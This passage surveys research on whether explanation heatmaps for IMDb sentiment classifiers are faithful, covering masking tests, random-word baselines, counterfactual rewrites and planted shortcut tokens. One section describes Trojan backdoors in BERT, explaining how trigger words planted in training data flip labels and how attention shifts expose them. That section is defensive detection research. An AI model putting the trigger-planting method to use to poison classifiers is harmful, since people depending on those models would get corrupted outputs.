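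Their method also checks whether masked texts produce unusual values inside the network. It records how these internal values vary on a validation set that includes masked texts, then compares the values for a new masked text against that record. The check can detect a problem, but passing it doesn't prove that there isn't one. With the new fine-tuning, masked texts consistently passed, except on a few datasets at 100% masking, and performance on intact texts did not drop on the 16 datasets.

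On SST-2, leave-one-out scored 171% and integrated gradients 106% when the methods kept the signs of their word scores. A method can exceed 100% because removing only the words that support the correct label can push the classifier towards the wrong one. Without signs, leave-one-out scored 55% and integrated gradients 45%. Attention weights have no sign, so the unsigned figures would be the fairer comparison for them.

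The highest score, 187%, came from searching for the masking order that degrades the classifier most. This search optimises the test score directly, so its success is little evidence of the test's quality.

None of the nine methods in the study was attention, so there is no evidence from the remedy best suited to a BERT classifier for or against that classifier's attention heatmaps. Applying the remedy to a classifier already fine-tuned in the ordinary way would also mean replacing that classifier.

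### Comparison with random words

Basu and Chakraborty leave the classifier alone and ask whether a heatmap's words do better than the same number of random words. They keep the top 20% of the tokens, remove or replace the rest, and compute how much of the prediction survives:

$$\mathrm{NSR}=\frac{s(x_r)-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}.$$

NSR stands for normalised score retention. Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the full text, $s(x_r)$ is its score when only the marked words remain intact, and $s(\varnothing)$ is its score for an empty text. If an empty text scores 0.50 in the example, "stale" and "waste" retain 0.40/0.45, or 89%, while "jokes" and "evening" retain 0.05/0.45, or 11%.

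The test then draws 50 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the heatmap's set. The win rate is the share of these random sets that retain less than the heatmap's set does. A heatmap that beats 45 of the 50 has a win rate of 90%, and a useless one should average about 50%. Because the random sets leave equally short and broken texts, much of the general damage from deletion cancels out.

A comparison with randomly chosen words is needed because a raw score can be high for any set of words. In a separate experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed sentences from the written reasoning of large language models. Raw comprehensiveness and the comparison with random sentences led to different results in 53 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score counted as a pass.

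One study tested attention on 500 IMDb reviews with seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. One version of the test deleted the unmarked words, and the other replaced them with words from other texts, excluding a list of words that could give away the label.

| Model | Win rate, words deleted | Win rate, words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 84.6% | 80.5% |
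| Mistral 7B | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| LFM2-2.6B | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| GPT-2 | 44.0% | 38.3% |

*Attention on IMDb, averaged over all layers and heads.*

Results on this one dataset vary widely between models. Attention does far better than random in Qwen and slightly worse than random in GPT-2. In Llama 3.1, it goes from roughly chance to clearly better than chance when the unmarked words are replaced instead of deleted. The same change lowered Llama 3.2's win rate from 86.4% to 42.6% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. With deletion, 18 of the 56 win rates for attention and gradients across four English datasets were below 50%, most of them for gradients.

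All seven models are decoders, like GPT-2, and received the task as a prompt. GPT-2's win rate on IMDb ranged from 34.8% to 75.4% depending on how the prompt was worded, and its accuracy never exceeded 42%. An explanation of such predictions is hardly comparable with a heatmap for a fine-tuned encoder that labels 93% of reviews correctly.

Basu and Chakraborty also report a smaller test of BERT on 500 IMDb reviews, comparing the marked words in each review with 100 random sets of words. (They count IMDb among ERASER's datasets, but the reviews are those of Maas and colleagues.) The words marked by gradients did significantly better than random in 57.4% of the reviews, those marked by attention in 33.2%, and those marked by LIME or integrated gradients in none.

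A result of zero is weaker evidence against a method than it seems. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and the paper applies a standard correction for running many tests at once. If that correction covers all 500 reviews, the number of significant results must be either zero or at least 50. A method could then beat every random set in 49 reviews and still be reported at 0%.

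Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with the retraining test, in which integrated gradients did best for RoBERTa on IMDb. Both the networks and the tests differ, and these figures don't show which difference is responsible. For BERT, attention at least beats random words in a good share of reviews, though in two thirds of reviews it was indistinguishable from chance on this test.

### Ten metrics and opposite rankings

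*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applied ten faithfulness metrics to the same heatmaps, including heatmaps for an LSTM and a transformer trained on IMDb. It did not test attention, so its results are evidence about the metrics. Two of the metrics are easy to compare. The deletion score is the average predicted probability as words are removed from a review, most important first, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average as the words are added back to an empty review in the same order, so higher is better.

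| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-SHAP | 0.210 | 0.760 |
| Occlusion | 0.210 | 0.760 |
| Feature ablation | 0.220 | 0.760 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.307 | 0.766 |
| Gradient | 0.363 | 0.770 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.599 | 0.800 |
| LIME | 0.638 | 0.817 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.655 | 0.819 |

*Existing methods on a transformer trained on IMDb.*

Apart from ties, the two metrics rank the eight methods in opposite orders. Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model to altered copies of a review much as LIME does, is the best by insertion and the worst by deletion. Anyone promoting one of these methods could find a metric that favours it.

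The insertion scores look especially doubtful given the settings. LIME and Kernel SHAP used only ten altered copies of each review, and the transformer's input could be 200 tokens long. Ten copies are far too few to estimate the influence of that many words, so these heatmaps were probably close to arbitrary, yet they ranked first. A comparison with random rankings would have shown whether an arbitrary order also scores well on this metric.

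Guo and colleagues propose to resolve the conflict by training a network to produce heatmaps that do well on all ten metrics. It had the best average rank on IMDb, 2.1 for the transformer and 2.3 for the LSTM. But they filtered its training examples by these same metrics and trained it on an objective derived from them, which gave it an advantage over the other methods.

They also prove that one heatmap can be optimal on all ten metrics if its scores match the effect of removing any set of words as closely as possible. Repetitive reviews can make this impossible. Suppose that deleting either "awful" or "waste" lowers the probability by only 0.02, because each can stand in for the other, but deleting both lowers it by 0.40. Deleting either "dull" or "slow" lowers it by 0.10, and deleting both lowers it by 0.20.

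A perfect heatmap would have to score "awful" below "dull" and "waste" below "slow", but give "awful" and "waste" a higher total than "dull" and "slow". No four numbers can meet all three conditions. Any heatmap for such a review must therefore be wrong about either single words or pairs, and which of these errors lowers its score will depend on the metric. This supports Neely and colleagues' doubt about a single ideal ranking.

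### What a pass on these tests is worth

Qwen's win rate of 94.9% is good evidence that, on average over these reviews, the most attended fifth of the tokens preserves more of the prediction than a random fifth. It does not show that the model made its decision by attending to those tokens, and Basu and Chakraborty say that their test concerns behaviour, not mechanism.

The result also covers more words than most people look at in a heatmap. A fifth of the average IMDb review is about 58 word pieces, and the test ignores how they rank within that set. The three or four darkest words could therefore be poor choices even if the whole set passes. An average over 500 reviews also doesn't show that the result holds for any particular review, although the same test can be run on a single review.

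Random words are a weak baseline for film reviews, since most words in a review have little to do with its verdict. A fixed list of words such as "awful", "waste" and "wonderful" would probably outperform them too, and anyone could write that list without looking inside a classifier. A heatmap should therefore also outperform such a list to show that it captures something about a particular network, preferably on reviews that the network misclassified.

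A failed test can also be misleading. Comprehensiveness may be low because the review repeats itself, and a score that is low when the tester deletes words may rise when the tester replaces them instead. The case against a heatmap is much stronger if the words it highlights do no better than random words under both deletion and replacement, including in a classifier trained to accept masks. No published study seems to have combined these tests for attention in a BERT classifier on IMDb.

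## What IMDb classifiers rely on and whether explanations find it

Ordinary reviews come with no record of which words a classifier relies on, so researchers have nothing to check a heatmap against. They can get a partial record by rewriting real reviews and seeing whether the label changes, or by planting a word that decides the label and checking whether an explanation highlights it.

### Why one word seldom decides a review

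IMDb is convenient for testing explanations because its two labels are equally common and anyone who reads English can tell whether a highlighted word expresses an opinion.

Classifying IMDb reviews by sentiment requires little more than word counts. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained a linear classifier on the word counts of 19,000 IMDb reviews, and it labelled 87.8% of 488 test reviews correctly. BERT, trained on the same reviews, labelled 93.2% correctly, a difference of about 26 reviews.

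Reviewers also repeat themselves. Madsen and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking "great" hardly matters, because the second sentence is also positive. Full reviews contain many more such cues. If a negative review's logit comes entirely from six cues, each adding −1, the probability of a positive label is 0.002. Deleting one cue raises it to 0.007, and even with five cues gone the label is still negative. Rewriting four of the six as praise, each now adding +1, gives a logit of +2 and flips the label. So rewriting can reveal a dependence that deleting single words misses.

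Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, measured how much of a review has to change before a classifier changes its prediction. Their program blanks out the words with the largest gradients and has a language model fill the gaps to suit the opposite label. It repeats this, blanking out different fractions of the text, to search for a small edit that flips the prediction.

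On 5,000 IMDb test reviews, the program flipped practically every label of a RoBERTa-large classifier that was 95.9% accurate. It changed 17.3% of the words on average, or about 40 words in a 230-word review. In another version of the experiment, which needed slightly larger edits, it flipped the label by changing 5% of the words or fewer in only 902 of the 5,000 reviews. The search doesn't guarantee the smallest possible edit, so these figures probably overstate how many words have to change to flip a label.

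There is also more than one way to flip a classifier's prediction. Ross and colleagues compared their program's edits with people's on 76 reviews where the human rewrite also changed the prediction. People changed 14.9% of the words and the program 17.9%, but the program changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. Evidence seems to add up across a review, so edits in quite different places can change the prediction. A heatmap that highlights three or four words can't represent this well, whatever method produced it.

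### Written ratings

The 902 reviews with small edits are useful because one simple feature may decide how they are classified. Ross and colleagues identified the words their program removed or inserted more often than word frequency would predict. To make a prediction negative, it mostly removed "10/10", "8/10", "7/10" and "9", along with "enjoyable". To make one positive, it removed "4/10", "4" and words such as "horrible".

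One review praises the acting and characters of a film set in the Second World War and ends with "7/10". Changing only the score, to "4/10", made the classifier label the review negative. Ross and colleagues conclude that when a review contains a score, the classifier may ignore everything else. They looked only at reviews whose label a small edit could flip, so the result doesn't show how often this happens across the dataset.

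Scores written in a review, such as "4/10", help a classifier predict the label because the labels come from star ratings, and a reviewer who types a score is usually repeating the rating. Relying on these scores becomes a problem when someone applies the classifier to reviews without them, or to a review that mentions another critic's score.

A developer would want a heatmap to expose this kind of dependence. But the best-known experiments on attention can't show whether it would, because Jain and Wallace replaced every word containing a digit before training. Their BiLSTM therefore couldn't learn the rule, although a BERT classifier fine-tuned on the raw reviews can.

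### Reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

Kaushik and colleagues asked crowdworkers to reverse the opinion in 2,500 IMDb reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives or ratings, while others kept the praise but undermined it, for example by changing a fictional world that "is fantastic" to one that is "supposed to be fantastic". A heatmap that shades "fantastic" in both versions would not show what changed.

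Two workers rewrote each review to reverse its verdict. The positions that both changed made up 42% of the positions that either changed in reviews of up to 50 tokens, and 16% in reviews of 301 to 329 tokens. So people who agree on a review's verdict often disagree about which words must change to reverse it.

Kaushik and colleagues then tested classifiers on the original reviews and on the rewritten ones:

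| Classifier | Training reviews | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| BiLSTM | 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 1,700 original | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Word counts | 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% |
| BiLSTM | 19,000 original | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| BERT | 19,000 original | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| BERT | 19,000 original and 1,700 rewritten | 93.2% | 93.9% |

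*Accuracy on 488 test reviews of each kind. The word-count classifier is a linear support vector machine, and this BiLSTM has no attention layer.*

The simple classifiers did badly on the rewritten reviews, while BERT lost about five points. The simple classifiers had learned some associations that have little to do with opinion. In the linear classifier, "romantic" counted towards a positive label and "horror" towards a negative one, presumably because IMDb users rate horror films lower. Workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so "horror" appears equally often in both versions of a review. When Kaushik and colleagues trained on both versions, the genre words lost their influence.

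They also removed from the training reviews every passage that workers had changed, then trained on what was left. The word-count classifier reached 57.8% accuracy on intact reviews and the BiLSTM 60.2%, so the unedited words carry a weak signal that simple models pick up. BERT reached 49.2%, no better than guessing, but 1,700 reviews with passages missing are poor training material.

The drop in accuracy may only partly reflect reliance on shortcuts, though, because the rewritten reviews have their own patterns. A word-count classifier trained on 1,700 rewritten reviews scored 91.2% on other rewritten reviews but only 58.3% on originals, probably because workers used the same stock phrases. BERT also distinguished rewritten reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

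*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) raises the further problem that people making small edits may change only some of the valid cues in a text. If a review rewritten as negative still contains genuine praise, a classifier that responds to the praise will give the wrong label without having used a shortcut.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers, rather than crowdworkers, rewrite 488 IMDb reviews without looking at any classifier's output. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the rewritten ones. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the rewritten ones, so the new reviews weren't much harder to understand.

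BERT got both versions right in 77.8% of the pairs. If its accuracy on these originals was also about 93.8%, it almost never got both versions wrong. In about 22% of the pairs, then, it got exactly one wrong, which means it gave both versions the same label even though the correct labels were opposite. In those pairs, changing the words that people considered decisive was not enough to change BERT's label.

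Gardner and colleagues point out that such tests can reveal a failure but can't prove that a classifier works as intended, because nobody can write every variant of a review. The figures are also several years old, and comparable results for newer encoders such as ModernBERT are hard to find.

Rewritten reviews show what a classifier depends on across many texts. They don't provide a correct heatmap for any single review, because an edit changes many words at once and a different edit might have worked just as well.

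### Planting a shortcut in IMDb

Bastings and colleagues solved this problem by planting the answer. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, which therefore appeared in no real review, and made them determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: one new token means a negative label and another means a positive one.
- Token in context: the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third new token is also present.
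- Ordered pair: the review contains both tokens, and whichever comes first determines the label. Neither means anything alone.

The last two resemble written ratings. In "3 out of 10", the "3" means little by itself, and the same tokens scattered through a review in another order wouldn't be a rating.

They made each planted example by inserting the tokens at random positions in a real review and setting the label according to the shortcut, regardless of the reviewer's opinion. In the two-token shortcuts, the tokens were at most 50 positions apart. These examples made the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so that a lone token would be neither unusual nor informative.

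Two checks establish that a classifier uses the shortcut. It must label nearly all planted test examples correctly, and a classifier trained only on ordinary reviews must do no better than chance on the same examples. Across three datasets and three shortcuts, the BERT classifiers scored at least 99.7% and the LSTMs at least 99.8%, while the ordinary classifiers scored 50%. The high scores therefore came from the shortcut, since the review text did not help predict these labels. Accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews hardly changed (BERT lost 0.2 points from 93.5%).

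Bastings and colleagues then ranked the tokens of each planted review by several attribution methods and computed

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap \mathrm{planted}(x)|}{k},$$

where $D$ is the set of planted reviews and $k$ is the number of planted tokens that matter, 1 or 2. A score of 0.5 on a two-token shortcut means that, on average, one of the two tokens is among the top two. In a review of 200 tokens, a random ranking would score about 0.01.

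| Method | BERT: single, context, ordered | LSTM: single, context, ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99, 0.62, 0.61 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 |

*Precision on planted IMDb reviews. Integrated gradients uses logits, with the mask token as the baseline for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.*

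The gradient norm, the simplest method, worked best for BERT. It found both tokens of the harder shortcuts far more reliably than the other methods did, although some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. For the LSTM, it typically found only one of the two tokens. Gradient times input always found the easiest shortcut, a single token, in the LSTM but missed it about 40% of the time in BERT. A developer who had tested gradient times input only on that shortcut in an LSTM would have trusted it far too much.

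Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. On BERT's single tokens, integrated gradients scored 0.99 with the mask token as baseline and logits as output, but 0.21 with the padding token and probabilities. Taking the mean of a gradient's entries instead of its length lowered precision on single tokens from 0.99 to about 0.4. All these results come from one training run per network, so small differences may be noise.

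Bastings and colleagues tested only the most popular attribution methods and left out attention, citing Bastings and Filippova's earlier paper for the view that attention has weak predictive power. That paper mainly argues that attention is the wrong tool for attribution, so the omission is not evidence that attention would have failed. Bastings and colleagues released the planted datasets and the trained networks, so someone could add attention to the comparison fairly easily.

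### Attention tested on beer reviews

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention against a known answer. They used 12,000 beer reviews and a BiLSTM much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, and made common function words determine the label.

They first gave every review a random label, so its real content couldn't help predict the label. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. The BiLSTM labelled over 97% of the 1,000 test reviews correctly. Without the articles it could only have guessed, with practically no chance of getting that many right. An explanation should therefore place nearly all of its weight on articles.

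The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so the heatmap was about as informative as one that shades every word equally.

In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. Those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. Zhou and colleagues trained each kind of network 11 times:

| Articles that determine the label | Attention to them (share of words) | Attention to the other articles (share of words) |
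|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10.3% ± 2.4% (7.9%) | none in the text |
| Those in the first half | 15.9% ± 25.7% (4.1%) | 5.9% ± 4.0% (3.8%) |
| Those in the second half | 12.0% ± 8.4% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) |

*Average attention over 11 training runs, with standard deviations where available.*

One network trained on the first-half version attended only to the right articles, so its heatmaps were perfect. Retraining did not reproduce this pattern, which explains the large standard deviation. All the networks were over 97% accurate. When the second half mattered, the useless articles received about as much attention as the useful ones, so a viewer could not have told them apart.

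The result weakens the case for heatmaps, but it may have a fairly simple explanation. About one in thirteen words in these reviews is an article, and a BiLSTM spreads information to neighbouring hidden states. Almost any position may therefore contain the answer, so the network would gain little by attending to the articles' own positions.

Rationale models, which select some of a review's words and classify the review from those alone, handled the same data easily. When Zhou and colleagues let them select about as many words as there were articles, most of them selected almost only articles. In the second experiment, though, some of their selections included articles unrelated to the label. Attribution methods also had trouble in a similar test with photographs of birds. SHAP did best, but on average only 69% of its scores fell inside the altered regions, which covered 40% of the image.

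### Attention to planted triggers in BERT

Security research on Trojan attacks has produced BERT classifiers for IMDb reviews that are known to rely on a particular word. In these attacks, someone adds a trigger word to some of the training reviews and changes their labels. The trained classifier works normally until the trigger appears. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, trained many such classifiers with neutral triggers such as "entirely". On IMDb, the triggers produced the wrong label 96.8% of the time, while accuracy on clean reviews was 90.3%, about the same as for classifiers trained without a trigger.

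Lyu and colleagues looked for heads in which most tokens give their highest weight to the same token, then checked whether inserting the trigger moved this focus to the trigger. In 79% of the Trojaned IMDb classifiers and only 10% of the clean ones, the focus of at least one head moved from an opinion word such as "brilliant" to the trigger. For heads that normally focus on [CLS], [SEP], commas or full stops, this happened in 86% of the Trojaned classifiers and 1% of the clean ones.

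*Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) reports that 90 of 95 Trojaned sentiment classifiers had at least one attention head in which most tokens attended mainly to the trigger, compared with none of the 94 clean classifiers.

Attention in BERT can therefore reflect a cue that decides the label. The shift of attention away from [SEP] also fits the idea that a head attends to [SEP] when the input contains nothing relevant to it. But most of the heads that shifted were in the last three layers, and Lyu and colleagues already knew the trigger when they searched for these heads. They didn't test whether a heatmap averaged over heads would have revealed the trigger to someone who didn't know it.

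They also tested how much the heads whose focus had moved contributed, by blocking everything that passed through them, including the residual connection. Accuracy on reviews with a trigger rose by 30.8 points, from about 3% to about 34%. The trigger still flipped the label in roughly two thirds of the reviews, so it must also have worked in ways that these heads don't show. Some of the 30.8-point gain may come from damage to the network, because a network guessing at random would label about half of these reviews correctly.

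Lyu and colleagues used these findings to build a detector that distinguished Trojaned IMDb classifiers from clean ones with 97% accuracy, compared with 69% for the best alternative. The detector first inserts thousands of neutral words into reviews and keeps those that flip the labels. Only then does it check whether attention moves to them. This order is sensible because the insertions establish which words matter before attention is used to help show what is abnormal about the network's response.

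The Trojan and beer experiments differ in several ways. A trigger occurs at one place in a review, whereas the articles appeared throughout. BERT has many heads where a pattern can appear, while the BiLSTM has a single set of attention weights. The Trojan test is also much easier to pass, because it requires only that some head focus on the trigger, while the beer test requires most of the attention to be on the right words. The experiments don't show which difference matters most, but attention probably works best at revealing a cue that occurs only once.

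### How far planted tokens stand for real opinions

Planted tokens should be easier to find than opinion words like "awful" or "charming". They decide the label alone or in pairs, have no synonyms, and no other word in the review can outweigh them. Opinion words are weaker and redundant with one another, and many reviews contain both praise and criticism.

Madsen and colleagues consider tests with planted cues the most valid of the earlier approaches they reviewed, but warn that a network may behave very differently on texts with the cue than on texts without it. If it does, the test can show only whether a method finds that sort of cue.

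Their own retraining test suggests that this worry is justified. The gradient norm scored 3.1% for a BiLSTM on ordinary IMDb reviews, hardly better than masking random words, whereas the same method found every planted token in the LSTM of Bastings and colleagues. The networks and scores differ, but a gap this large suggests that success on one strong cue is poor evidence of how a method will do on a review with thirty weak ones. Part of the reason may be that the gradient norm has no sign, which does no harm when only one word matters but is a handicap in a mixed review.

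Planted tokens are a much better stand-in for written ratings, because a rating is also short, rare and able to override the rest of the text. The results of Bastings and colleagues are a good reason to try the gradient norm first when checking whether a BERT classifier relies on scores like "3/10". They offer much less guidance on which of a reviewer's complaints mattered most to the classifier.

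Before explaining the real classifier, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a similar one that is certain to depend on a known feature and checking whether the planned method highlights that feature. Failure should count for more than success, since a method that misses an obvious cue is unlikely to be reliable on subtle ones. It also helps to plant the cue once per review, rather than at every thirteenth word, so that a failure can't be attributed to the cue being everywhere.

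### From IMDb to other tasks

Some of what a classifier learns from IMDb doesn't hold for other kinds of review. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on either 3,400 original IMDb reviews or the same number of reviews in a mix of originals and rewritten ones. Training on the mix raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. The BiLSTM gained 17 points on Amazon reviews. Since the training sets were the same size, the original reviews had probably taught the classifiers some patterns that only work on IMDb.

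Shortcuts are a bigger problem in some other tasks. Kaushik and colleagues also trained BERT on 500,000 sentence pairs to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. It was 90.4% accurate on ordinary pairs but only 54.3% accurate when workers had rewritten the first sentence to change the answer. On IMDb, its accuracy had dropped by five points. Gardner and colleagues found a similar pattern across ten datasets. BERT classified both the original and the altered version correctly for 77.8% of the IMDb reviews. This was the second-best result, and eight of the other datasets scored 59% or lower. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ between datasets, but film review classifiers seem to rely relatively little on shortcuts. A heatmap method that works on them has therefore not been tested on the harder cases.

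Attention scores much higher on some tasks than on IMDb. In the retraining test, a BiLSTM's attention scored 29.8% on IMDb, but 66.5% on diabetes diagnosis and between 66.5% and 77.7% on three sets of artificial reading questions. On the hardest of these sets, integrated gradients scored only 25.9%. In the diabetes and reading tasks, a few words or sentences usually determine the answer, as Jain and Wallace also suspected for diabetes. But attention scored 7.6% on anaemia diagnosis, which uses the same kind of hospital records, so the type of text doesn't reliably predict how well attention scores.

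Tests with planted shortcuts also give mixed results. For BERT, the gradient norm had a precision of at least 0.99 with all three shortcuts, both on single sentences from film reviews and on toxic comments, so this finding seems to carry over. For the LSTM, the gradient norm's precision on single tokens was 1.00 on IMDb but 0.37 on toxic comments. Bastings and colleagues note that one phrase can make a comment toxic, whereas a film review's label depends on its dominant sentiment.

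In Basu and Chakraborty's comparison of the most attended words with random words, the results for decoders vary by dataset, even between two sets of film reviews. With deletion, Mistral's most attended words beat random ones 83.8% of the time on IMDb but only 57.5% on single sentences. GPT-2 scored lowest of the seven models on IMDb but highest on sorting news articles by topic (70.8%).
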